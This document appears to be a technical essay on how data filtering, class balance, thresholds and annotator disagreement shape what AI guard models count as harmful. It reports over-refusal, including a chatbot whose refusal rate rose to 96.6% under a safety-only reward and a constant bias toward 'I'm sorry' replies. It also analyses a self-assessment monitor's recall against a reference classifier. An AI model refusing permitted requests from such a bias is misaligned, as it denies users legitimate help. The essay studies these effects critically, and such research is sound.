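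Annotators may spend whole days reading threats, abuse and descriptions of violence, which can be distressing. Language-model judges can take over much of this work, and evidence from Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggests that they agree most on this kind of material. They agree least on topics such as credit scores and visa applications, which people can label without distress. It would therefore be sensible to leave clear, graphic cases mostly to judges and reserve people's time for advice, quotation and other disputed matters.

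Whatever the judge's role, the team should store its verdict beside the existing label instead of replacing the label or deleting the item. The team can then count the mismatches for each kind of message and have people read a sample. If most of the mismatches on questions about old letters are slips, the team can safely let the judge filter them. If they reflect different readings of the policy, the team should clarify the policy first.

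## Balancing and relabelling data before training

Quality filters usually remove more of one class than the other before training. Suppose a team starts with 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful messages, and its filters delete 5% of the safe ones and 30% of the harmful ones, leaving 950 safe and 700 harmful. The team can train on that mix, or drop, repeat or generate examples until it reaches a ratio it prefers. Either way, the ratio affects which messages the classifier flags, even if every remaining label is right.

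Balancing can remove a lot of data. *DT-Guard* discarded about 310,000 of the 1.12 million samples left after filtering, to balance the risk categories and reach a ratio of roughly 5.5 safe examples to 4 unsafe and 0.5 "borderline". This mix was meant to give the model enough unsafe examples to learn from and enough safe ones to avoid blocking harmless requests.

### How doubling the safe examples changes a verdict

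By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message x is harmful are

P(harmful | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | safe)] × [P(harmful) / P(safe)].

The first factor on the right measures how much more likely the message is to appear in harmful text than in safe text. The second is the ratio of harmful to safe examples in the data. If a team doubles the safe examples by drawing more from the same safe distribution, the first factor stays the same and the second halves, so the odds of harm halve for every message.

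Take a message with a 0.60 probability of being harmful. Its odds are 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. After the doubling they are 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43. A classifier that flags anything above 0.5 used to block this message and now lets it through. In general, multiplying the safe examples by m turns a probability p into

p / (p + m(1 − p)),

so the 50% threshold rises to m / (1 + m) on the original scale, just as it would if a filter had kept only one in m harmful examples. On a logarithmic scale, the team has subtracted the same constant from every message's odds.

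Deleting safe examples before training makes a model overestimate the probability of harm. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives the standard correction. If a team kept half of its safe examples, a predicted probability of 0.60 corresponds to 0.43 on the full data. The correction is exact only if the model's predictions are otherwise perfect.

The effect also depends on which safe examples the team adds. Suppose the data has 100 messages that repeat a threat and ask whether to take it seriously, with 60 labelled harmful and 40 safe. Adding 40 more safe messages of this kind lowers their harmful share from 60% to 43%. Adding only soup recipes leaves the share at 60%, and a classifier that can tell recipes from threats will probably judge these messages much as before. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports a related failure with SMOTE, a method that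 creates artificial examples of the rarer class by blending real ones. The blends change what that class looks like, so the usual correction for class balance didn't repair the model's probabilities.

Rebalancing can be sensible because missing a threat may be worse than blocking a harmless question. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves how to change the proportion of negative examples so that an ordinary classifier accounts for how much worse one error is than the other. It also argues that rebalancing has little effect on some common types of classifier. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) adds that a classifier usually becomes more accurate on the class a team oversamples but less accurate overall, unless the team corrects for the change.

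A simpler option is to leave the data alone and move the decision threshold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on resampling, concludes that tuning the threshold shifts a model's decisions in the same way as resampling, without distorting its predicted probabilities. Much of the review's evidence comes from medical prediction, including ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients, where resampling did not systematically improve models' ability to tell cases apart.

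### A balanced and an unbalanced guard model

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested how class balance affects a guard model for Taiwanese users. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe, and again on a balanced set of 2,336. Both sets had about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the balanced set had about 14,000 fewer safe ones.

The balanced model caught 96.2% of unsafe test prompts, compared with 94.0% for the unbalanced model, but it also wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe prompts, compared with 0.2%. Both differences are in the direction the formula predicts, but the test had only 665 prompts, so they amount to three more unsafe prompts caught and four more false alarms.

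The formula would allow a far larger shift. When the unbalanced set has 13 times as many safe examples as the balanced one, the balanced model's 50% threshold corresponds to about 7% on the unbalanced model's scale. Few test prompts seem to have fallen between those values. Earlier filtering may have removed such prompts, since the team excluded those that annotators marked "Not Sure" and drew its safe examples from text with low toxicity scores. If so, the test can't reveal much about the effect of balancing, which mainly changes how borderline prompts are classified.

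The unbalanced model also ranked the prompts slightly better. Changing the threshold alone can't improve ranking, so the model probably learned something from the extra safe prompts. That is a reason not to delete them just to reach a round ratio.

### How Qwen3Guard gets its "controversial" label

Alibaba's Qwen team deliberately used the effect of class balance. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team collected 1.19 million prompts and replies, some labelled by people and others generated by models. Several Qwen models labelled the unlabelled items, and the team combined their labels by voting. The combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled set.

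The team also wrote pairs of similar prompts with opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't treat "make" as a sign of harm. But in that pair, "bomb" appears only in the unsafe prompt, so the classifier could learn to treat that word as a sign of harm instead.

In early experiments, the team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, starting from equal numbers, made the model more permissive. Some borderline test items changed from unsafe to safe. The team then used this effect to look for items near the boundary:

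1. It split the training data into halves, A and B.
2. On half A, it trained a strict model and a loose model, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Both models labelled half B. Items on which they conflicted became "controversial".
4. The team repeated the process with the halves reversed.

The technical report describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples. This contradicts the team's own finding, and the two descriptions are probably swapped.

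The choice of ratios determines how many items become controversial. If the strict model trained on twice as many unsafe examples and the loose model on twice as many safe ones, they would conflict on items with an original probability between 33% and 67%. Tripling would widen the band to 25%–75%. The team tuned its ratios on a validation set.

Qwen3Guard's written policy defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context, or on which different applications might disagree. In the pipeline, the label mostly means that two models disagreed. Human annotators had marked some items controversial, but too few to train on. If every Qwen model had voted "safe" on questions about slurs in old letters, the strict and loose models would probably both have learned to call them safe, even if two in five people objected. Conversely, the models might disagree about a coded insult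 because they had rarely seen it, even if people all recognised it. Neither this label nor *DT-Guard*'s "borderline" label can replace a record of human disagreement. *DT-Guard* uses "borderline" for items on which one model, GLM-5.1, gave split verdicts over three runs, and a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt is unchanged.

In practice, the label can also cover more than the policy defines as harm. Qwen3Guard's policy on "politically sensitive topics" covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events and public figures. Chu and colleagues tested the model in strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, and found 21 false alarms on Taiwanese prompts, 18 of which involved politics. One prompt asked a chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. The impersonation might be objectionable, but the prompt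 didn't ask for false claims about the war. Strict mode produced roughly three times as many false alarms as loose mode, which counts controversial items as safe.

After adding the controversial labels, the Qwen team split the data again and relabelled each half with help from models trained on the other. The larger Qwen3-32B served as the teacher. Relabelling raised the four-billion-parameter guard model's average F1 on English prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode, which the team attributes to the removal of noisy labels. The strict-mode gain came entirely from one of the seven benchmarks, ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, while changes on the other six cancelled out.

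### Benchmarks with different thresholds

The results for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard show that no single threshold suits all the public datasets. These are its F1 scores on English prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
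| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Switching the same model from strict to loose mode raises its score by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15.4 on Aegis. The Qwen team attributes this to the policies behind the labels. Some policies allow a borderline prompt because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others call for blocking it before it reaches the chatbot. The two modes' scores are much closer on replies, where the classifier's input includes what the chatbot wrote.

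Part of the gap may come from how common unsafe prompts are in each dataset. Suppose strict mode catches 95% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, while loose mode catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%. If half the prompts are unsafe, strict mode has the better F1, 0.95 against 0.88. If only 7% are unsafe, roughly the share in ToxicChat, loose mode has the better F1, 0.83 against 0.73, even though the policy is the same. Whatever the cause of the gap, a team that tunes its classifier for F1 on ToxicChat will tend to get a more lenient one than a team that tunes on Aegis.

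Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 uses the better of its two modes for each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard model, PolyGuard. An operator who knows which policy it wants can reasonably choose a mode, but the other guard models in the comparison had only one setting for all seven benchmarks. On English replies, Qwen3Guard leads even with strict mode alone, averaging 83.6 against 79.9 for the best rival.

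In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the standard for what counts as unsafe while keeping the messages the same. Annotators sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompts with replies into five levels of severity. The strict standard counts everything above "benign" as unsafe, while the loose one counts only the top two levels. Even with a threshold tuned for each standard, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict standard to 67.1 under the loose one.

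Some of that fall also comes from the drop in the unsafe share from 50% to 25%. A classifier that flagged every message would have an F1 of 66.7 under the strict standard and 40.0 under the loose one. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.67 under the strict standard, so its tuned threshold almost certainly flagged every message. A good F1 is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is usable.

Moving a threshold also can't turn one policy into another if the classifier ranks messages by the wrong quality. The classifier may give a mild insult a near-certain probability of breaking the rules and a veiled threat a lower one, so raising the threshold would release the threat first. Ding and colleagues trained their own model to predict severity instead, and its F1 fell only from 84.0 to 78.3. That model learned severity from the scores of a language-model judge, which matched human severity labels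 on about 70% of prompts.

### Cleaner data on the same frontier

A change in caution can look like an improvement in data quality. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) cleaned PKU-SafeRLHF, a Peking University dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies. They used the guard model MD-Judge to estimate how likely each reply was to be safe, and deleted a pair if the reply that people had judged less safe scored at least 0.25 higher than the other. This removed 577 of 26,872 pairs, or about 2%.

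The team then trained two versions of a small chatbot with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the cleaned data. The version trained on the cleaned data was considerably safer on requests for adult content, a weak point of earlier models. The team had used MD-Judge both to choose the deletions and to score the results, which could have inflated the gain, but the chatbot also improved when scored with Llama Guard 3. That second score is a useful check because the two guard models agree only modestly in other tests.

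Tran and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to those of the starting model. Safety training includes a penalty for moving too far from that model. Weakening the penalty makes the chatbot safer but often less helpful, and varying its strength traces out a frontier of the best available combinations of safety and helpfulness. Chatbots trained on the cleaned data typically fell on the same frontier as those trained on the full data, so the team could have reached a similar result by keeping all the pairs and weakening the penalty.

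This resembles lowering a classifier's threshold, which catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. A better classifier would catch more harm without raising more false alarms, and better data should likewise have made the chatbot safer without making it less helpful. In every deleted pair, the preferred reply was the one MD-Judge rated less safe, so removing those pairs left less data to counteract the push towards caution.

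Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. Safety training made the chatbot more likely to begin replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry", even when the prompt was random word fragments. The training had added a roughly constant bias toward refusing, much as a change in class balance adds a constant to every message's log odds. When the team subtracted this bias as the chatbot generated its replies, the share of comparisons it won rose from 0.59 to 0.67 while safety stayed high. The bias also appeared after training on the full data, so the cleaning hadn't created it.

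The 577 labels may still have been wrong, since correcting real mistakes can also move a chatbot along its frontier, particularly if the mistakes all point the same way. But a higher safety score after cleaning isn't evidence enough that they were, and a team should measure how much helpfulness it lost before crediting the filter.

### When a guard model labels the next dataset

Finished guard models often label or filter data for other models. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for keeping a chatbot safe during later training, uses WildGuard to check newly generated replies, then either deletes or rewrites the flagged ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains monitors to predict Llama Guard's verdict from a language model's internal activity. In an early trial, many replies had been cut short, so their labels described unfinished text.

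*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 to label the training data for smaller classifiers, because it had the highest average F1 across harm categories of the models tested and the fewest false alarms on harmless text. That average was only 0.517, though, and classifiers trained on its labels will tend to copy its mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed 44% of the unsafe prompts among Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese prompts, often because they used local slang. A smaller classifier trained on its labels for such prompts would learn to treat much of this slang as safe.

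The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. In one version, a reply earned a reward only if Qwen3Guard labelled it "safe", so "controversial" replies earned nothing. A disagreement between two classifiers over an item's label could therefore affect what the chatbot would write. Training with this reward raised the chatbot's refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%, measured on replies it gave without first reasoning at length. With a second reward, which also favoured helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate was 5.3%.

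Several guard models can also inherit judgements from the same source. Versions of Qwen3-235B helped label the data for Qwen3Guard and *YuFeng-XGuard*, which are both built on Qwen3. As with panels of judges, this shared origin makes their agreement weaker evidence.

This loop can make a temporary change of threshold permanent. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 messages that repeat a threat were labelled harmful. After the team doubles its safe examples, the harmful share falls to 43% and the classifier passes all such messages. The team can still reverse this by restoring the old ratio or lowering the threshold, because it has the 60 original labels. But if it uses the classifier to label next year's data and saves only the resulting labels, 100 new messages of this kind would all enter the dataset as safe. Restoring the old ratio would no longer help, because none of the new messages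 would have a "harmful" label to give more weight to.

A later team could undo the shift if each verdict were saved with the classifier's probability, such as 0.43, and the class balance the classifier was trained on. The distillation recipe also kept the original labels, to check how often they agreed with Llama Guard's, and used Llama Guard to label only the training data, not the benchmark.

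## Keeping disagreement in the training data

A team that stores every annotator's vote can keep disputed items without overruling the minority. It can train on the distribution of votes, predict each annotator's vote separately, choose whose predicted votes count, or treat the dispute as a problem with the policy. A classifier still has to block or allow each message, so these methods only postpone the decision. But they let the team decide openly and change the decision later without collecting new labels.

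### Training on the share of votes

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If two of five annotators consider a question about a slur in an old letter harmful, its soft label is 0.4 harmful and 0.6 safe. Training then usually minimises the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

Here qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, and pₖ is the probability the model gives to that label. Under a majority vote, q would be 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful". With natural logarithms, the losses for this message are:

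| Model's probability of "harmful" | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model toward certainty that the message is safe, whereas the soft-label loss is lowest when the model predicts a 40% chance that the message is harmful. The soft-label loss equals the average loss over the five votes, so a team can get the same effect by entering the message five times, once with each vote.

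Soft labels need several votes per message but almost no extra computing. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the spread of votes estimates the probability of each label far better than any one annotator's vote. With five votes, the estimate is still rough. If 40% of a large pool would object to a message, the share among five random annotators has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. These errors average out over many similar messages, but there may be too few examples of a rare kind of message for this to happen.

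The operator picks a threshold at deployment. At 50%, the classifier allows the question about the letter, just as a majority vote would. Using the same model, the operator could block anything above 30% on a children's chatbot, or only messages above 70% on a chatbot for historians. The threshold should also vary with the kind of harm, because the share of people who object to a message doesn't measure how much damage it could do.

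*Bielik Guard*, which trains a Polish guard model on vote shares, deliberately reports no agreement figure, on the grounds that such figures assume a single correct label. That is a fair criticism of using kappa as a target, but publishing the figure would still have helped outsiders look for careless work or unclear instructions.

Some of the benefit may not require retraining. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident classifiers, divides the model's output scores by one number fitted on separate data. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) says it is unclear how much of the gain from vote shares this adjustment could provide. In a classifier with two labels, temperature scaling never changes the ranking of messages or moves one across the 50% line, so it can lower the classifier's confidence overall but can't help it identify which messages people dispute.

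### One output per annotator

A soft label doesn't record who objected. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information by giving each annotator a separate output. A shared language model turns the text into a vector, and a small layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. During training, the loss for each text includes only the outputs for annotators who labelled it. The label for a new text is decided by a vote across all the outputs.

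One test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. A single model with a separate output for each annotator predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. It took 22.3 minutes to train, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158.4 minutes and gave an F1 of only 53.5.

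The model with separate outputs had higher precision than the majority-label model (59.0% against 49.5%) but lower recall (60.0% against 68.8%). By these figures, the majority-label model flagged roughly 39% more posts than the annotators' majority did, and the model with separate outputs only about 2% more. Most of the disagreements between the two models were false alarms by the majority-label model, typically on posts containing slurs or the names of social groups. A model with separate outputs might therefore be better at allowing questions about old letters, but this one also missed more hateful posts.

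The method needs many labels from each person. Gab's annotators averaged about 4,800 each. In an emotion dataset, some of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 100 texts, and separate outputs beat majority labels on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, that rose to four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. Muhumuza and colleagues built a similar model for HateXplain and gave separate outputs only to the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts. A cut-off like this is itself a quality filter, because it removes the views of people who labelled less.

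One way round this is to group annotators who label items similarly. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used kappa to measure agreement between each pair of annotators, clustered those who agreed most, and trained one output per cluster. If everyone had labelled every item, they kept the annotators separate. Across 13 hate speech datasets, this raised the average macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, from 61.2 to 73.9.

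Two weak baselines account for much of that gain. On the English data, which is the same Gab collection, the majority-label model scored 47.4, about what a classifier that never flagged anything would get. In isiZulu it scored 21.0, close to what it would get by giving every post the same label. Without these two datasets, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to about 6.3. The labels used for scoring were also majority votes, so the test can't show whether the clusters preserved minority views.

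### Predicting a split and predicting a person

In a 2025 competition, 15 teams tried to predict the split of votes on a text, the label each annotator would give, or both (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None covered harmful content, though the 2023 edition had included hate speech.

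On irony, the best system's predicted share of votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for always guessing the most common split. Much of the best system's error may be unavoidable because most texts had only about five votes. When opinion is evenly divided, even a perfect prediction of how a large population would vote would miss the share among five voters by about 19 points on average.

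Predicting each annotator's labels was harder. The best system got 28.9% of irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label. With 506 annotators, there was little data on each one. Predictions were much better for paraphrases, where the same four people had labelled everything. But the leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which a guard model wouldn't have for a new message.

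The three highest-ranked teams overall predicted individual votes and then added them up. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did this by putting ten of an annotator's earlier labels in a language model's prompt. This avoids training a model for each person but needs a separate prediction for every annotator. On irony, a team that trained directly on the vote shares (soft labels), with no information about annotators, tied for first place in predicting the split. An operator who only needs to know how many people would object can therefore reasonably start with soft labels.

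If the operator also needs to know who would object, predicted votes are more useful. They can help show which verdicts are less reliable. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured the variance of the predicted votes, which is 0 when all the votes agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.049 when the model's verdict was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. They suggest sending high-variance posts to human moderators, or flagging some of those that the model narrowly classifies as harmless.

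### Choosing whose predicted votes count

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the operator choose the voters. Their system works in four steps:

1. The operator fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by specifying traits such as gender, race or political affiliation.
2. The system randomly picks annotators with those traits from the training data and predicts how each would rate a new comment.
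3. It combines their ratings into a verdict, then repeats the process with many other juries of the same composition.
4. It returns the median verdict and shows how often the juries differed.

The training data had 107,620 comments with five labels each, from 17,280 people. Each person labelled about 31 comments on average, far too few to train a separate output for each annotator. The model therefore works like a film recommender, combining what it learns about a person with what it learns about others who share their traits. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The main extra requirement is a survey of annotators' personal traits, which some may not want to answer.

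Eighteen online moderators designed their own juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the juries implied by the original dataset. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury clearly matters, but we can't tell from this figure whether the new verdicts were better.

The number of jury seats given to the affected group works much like a threshold. In the earlier five-rater example, members of the group marked the messages harmful 90% of the time and others 20%. If the group has two of the 12 seats, on average 32% of the jury will vote "harmful". The average rises to 43% with four seats and 55% with six, so the verdict usually becomes "harmful" only at the sixth seat. The operator has to defend how many seats it gives the group, whereas in a majority vote of the original annotators, the group's share depends on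 who happened to be in the pool.

### Keeping disagreement in safety training

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for an AI model to reflect differing values. The model can present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or match how views are distributed in a population. Presenting a range is of little use to a guard model, which must allow or block content. Choosing a jury resembles adopting a perspective, and soft labels aim to match a distribution. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), researchers have often audited models' values, but few papers have tried to train models to match a distribution of human values.

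Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested ways of handling disagreement in chatbot training. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales. They then trained seven chatbots to prefer less toxic replies, using different versions of the same ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of each chatbot's output from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change from the untrained version:

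| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping disagreement reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. But the versions of the training data differ in size. The version that keeps disagreement has 5,475 ratings, while the version that requires full agreement has roughly 260 items, because raters fully agreed on about 15% of the 1,761 prompt-reply pairs. Comparing average ratings with majority ratings is fairer because both start from the same 1,761 pairs, and averaging still did better.

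Part of that advantage probably comes from the five-point scale. Most replies had about three raters, who could easily give three different ratings, and the team broke ties at random. This would explain why the majority rating did little better than one person's rating. Three raters choosing between "safe" and "harmful" can't tie, so a guard model might gain less from keeping every vote.

A lower toxicity score doesn't necessarily mean that disputed cases were judged better, either. The score reflects GPT-4o-mini's judgments, which agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 replies. The experiments also didn't measure helpfulness, so some of the improvement could have come from greater caution. The results are a good argument against keeping only unanimous ratings, but they are weak evidence about what a classifier should count as harmful.

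### Sending disputed items back to the policy

None of these methods fixes an unclear rule. If the policy doesn't specify whether users may quote slurs, a soft label of 0.4 only reflects how annotators guessed. The team can collect disputed items of the same kind, ask annotators which part of the policy they relied on, and have the policy's owner write the missing sentence. Annotators then relabel only the affected items. This requires stored votes and reasons, and takes more staff time than computing time.

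The best evidence that rewriting annotation guidelines can work comes from Röttger and colleagues, who found that detailed guidelines produced far higher agreement than a short definition. However, annotators can also agree when they apply a bad rule. Oesterling and colleagues call for better tools to explain why annotators disagree, which would help a team find the sentence in its guidelines that needs rewriting.

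Until the policy changes, the operator must choose whether the classifier allows or blocks disputed messages by default. A platform can hold a disputed post for a moderator, but a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds. Which cases moderators should see is also uncertain. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* notes that a model's own uncertainty can select them, but that annotator disagreement might be a better signal.

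### Carelessness, group labels and single rules

Soft labels preserve careless votes along with sincere ones, and the damage depends on the kind of carelessness. If 10% of annotators click at random, a soup recipe that everyone else calls safe gets a soft label of 5% harmful, and the question about the old letter moves from 40% to 41%. Few operators would set a threshold at which these shifts change the decision. But if 15% of annotators always click "safe", the label for the letter question falls from 40% to 34%, and an operator with a 35% threshold would now allow it.

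Teams should therefore remove spam before they preserve disagreement. Ali and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes, or giving the same rating on all five questions. Teams should apply the last rule carefully, because ratings that seem contradictory can be sincere. Of the replies that people rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% also counted as toxic. With separate outputs, a team can look for annotators whose predicted votes hardly depend on the text and exclude those annotators from the final vote without relabelling anything.

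Critics also argue that demographic groups are poor stand-ins for individual views, and the evidence largely supports them. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement on toxicity within each group was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44). Chatbots trained on women's ratings differed from those trained on men's by only 0.035 in toxicity, less than half the gap between training on every rating and training on the majority rating. In the 2025 competition, the winning team gained a lot from using annotators' past labels and almost nothing from using their demographics, though nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model.

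This is a reason to predict individuals, as jury learning does, or to group people by how they vote. Belay and colleagues' clusters need no personal data, but the operator can't tell from a cluster whether its members belong to the group that a message attacks. Suvarna and colleagues asked annotators whether each post would be toxic to its target group, and members and non-members gave significantly different ratings. Group membership is therefore useful for that question, even if it is a weak predictor of a person's view of harm in general.

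Soft labels and juries don't let any one group's objection block a message. Others worry that such a veto would keep expanding the definition of harm, and that worry is sound. If eight groups each objected independently to 5% of harmless messages, a classifier that respected every objection would block about 34% of them. In one scenario that Gordon and colleagues describe, a third of the jury seats go to the group a post is about, which gives its members more influence but not control. Listening to that group can also narrow the definition when outsiders see harm that members don't, which happened often in Suvarna and colleagues' data.

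A company or a law may need one rule for everyone. Users should get the same answer to the same question, and they can't easily appeal against a verdict that depends on a simulated jury. If the law settles a case, annotators' opinions shouldn't affect the verdict, and a vote that contradicts the law is an error under a policy that applies it. Where the rule leaves room for judgement, the company can apply a single threshold to everyone and still keep the votes. It can then see which messages its rule decides against a large minority of annotators, and reconsider if the law or its users change. Operators can decide how to treat messages that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", but each still has to choose one rule for its own service.

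### Matching the response to the cause

Annotators may disagree because someone made an error, the policy is unclear or their values differ, and the right response depends on the cause. A team can often find the cause by showing the annotators the item again, along with the policy and each other's reasons.

If an annotator withdraws an answer because they misread the message or the instructions, the team should correct the label. It should keep the old vote in the records but leave it out of the soft label, so that the classifier isn't trained on a mistake.

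If annotators read the same policy sentence differently, or find no sentence that applies, the team should rewrite the policy and relabel that kind of message. Training on their split labels would only teach the classifier how often people guess each way.

If annotators agree on what the policy says but still disagree about whether a message is harmful, someone with authority over the policy should decide. Soft labels or a jury can help by showing how many people object and who they are. The record should include the votes, the threshold or jury used, the reason for choosing it, and the name of the person responsible.

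In the case of the old letter, suppose one of the two people who objected had misread the user as insulting someone, and withdraws the vote. The other understands that the user is asking a question but thinks a chatbot shouldn't repeat slurs at all. One of the four remaining votes is an objection, so the soft label is now 25% harmful, and the remaining dispute is about values. A company that decides to allow such questions can add that rule to its policy and train on "safe", while keeping the dissenting vote on file in case it later builds a version for children.

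## Auditing a pipeline for changes in what it counts as harm

Before releasing a classifier, developers usually measure its performance on a test set. But they normally filter their data before setting the test items aside, so the test set has passed the same filters as the training data. In the earlier example with five raters, a unanimity rule cut disputed messages from 10% of the data to less than 1%. A classifier that got every disputed message wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on the filtered test set, but ten points on the original data.

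A test reveals less about changes in what counts as harm if a language-model judge supplied both the training labels and the reference answers. Suppose people consider 40 of 100 questions about slurs in old letters harmful, while the judge marks 90 of them harmful. A classifier trained on the judge's labels might block all 100. It would be right 90% of the time by the judge's answers, but only 40% of the time by people's. Outside benchmarks are also unreliable checks, because some contain mostly items that annotators agreed on, and their thresholds for harm differ.

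### What a recall of 78% measures

A recall figure depends on the reference answers used to calculate it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic monitoring method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the user may have made a harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

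These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which is useful for evaluating a first check that takes little compute. They don't measure the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches. Suppose the stronger classifier finds only 70% of the harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those. Self-assessment would then catch 55% of all harmful conversations if it caught none of the ones the stronger classifier missed, and 85% if it caught all of them.

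The false-positive rate has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the stronger classifier had missed such a conversation, the test would count self-assessment's correct flag as a false alarm. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1% of a million conversations. Self-assessment would flag 7,800 of those and 9,900 others, and someone would have to read a sample of the 9,900 to estimate how many were harmful.

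Anthropic's summary states that the 78% figure compares Claude's self-assessment with a reference classifier, but readers can easily miss this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), reported that self-assessment caught 78% of potential violations, without mentioning the classifier. The article also says that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the training examples, and that Claude was then rewarded partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the reference classifier uses the same model or a similar prompt, part of the 78% reflects how well Claude learned to imitate the classifier.

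According to the article, recall at the same false-positive rate also rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Larger models may be better at recognising harm, or they may only agree more often with the reference classifier. Labels from people who had seen neither the models' verdicts nor the classifier's would help tell these explanations apart.

### When more than one label is defensible

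Human labels avoid this circularity, but some messages have no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced-choice ratings, where the rater must pick one answer, with response-set ratings, where the rater can select every answer that seems reasonable.

Suppose 100 people see the question about the old letter. Of these, 25 consider only "harmful" reasonable, 45 consider only "safe" reasonable, and 30 could accept either. If the 30 split evenly under a forced choice, 40 people answer "harmful" and the majority label is "safe". If all 30 answered "harmful" instead, 55 people would give that answer and it would become the majority label, although nobody's view of the message had changed. Response sets would show that 55 people accept "harmful" and 75 accept "safe".

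Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ is the distribution of raters' considered views, E describes the mistakes they make in reporting them, and F describes how they choose when they have to pick one answer. O is the distribution of forced choices that the team sees. For the letter, assuming no mistakes, the "harmful" share in O is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40. A team that stores only the 40% figure can't tell how many raters would have accepted either answer.

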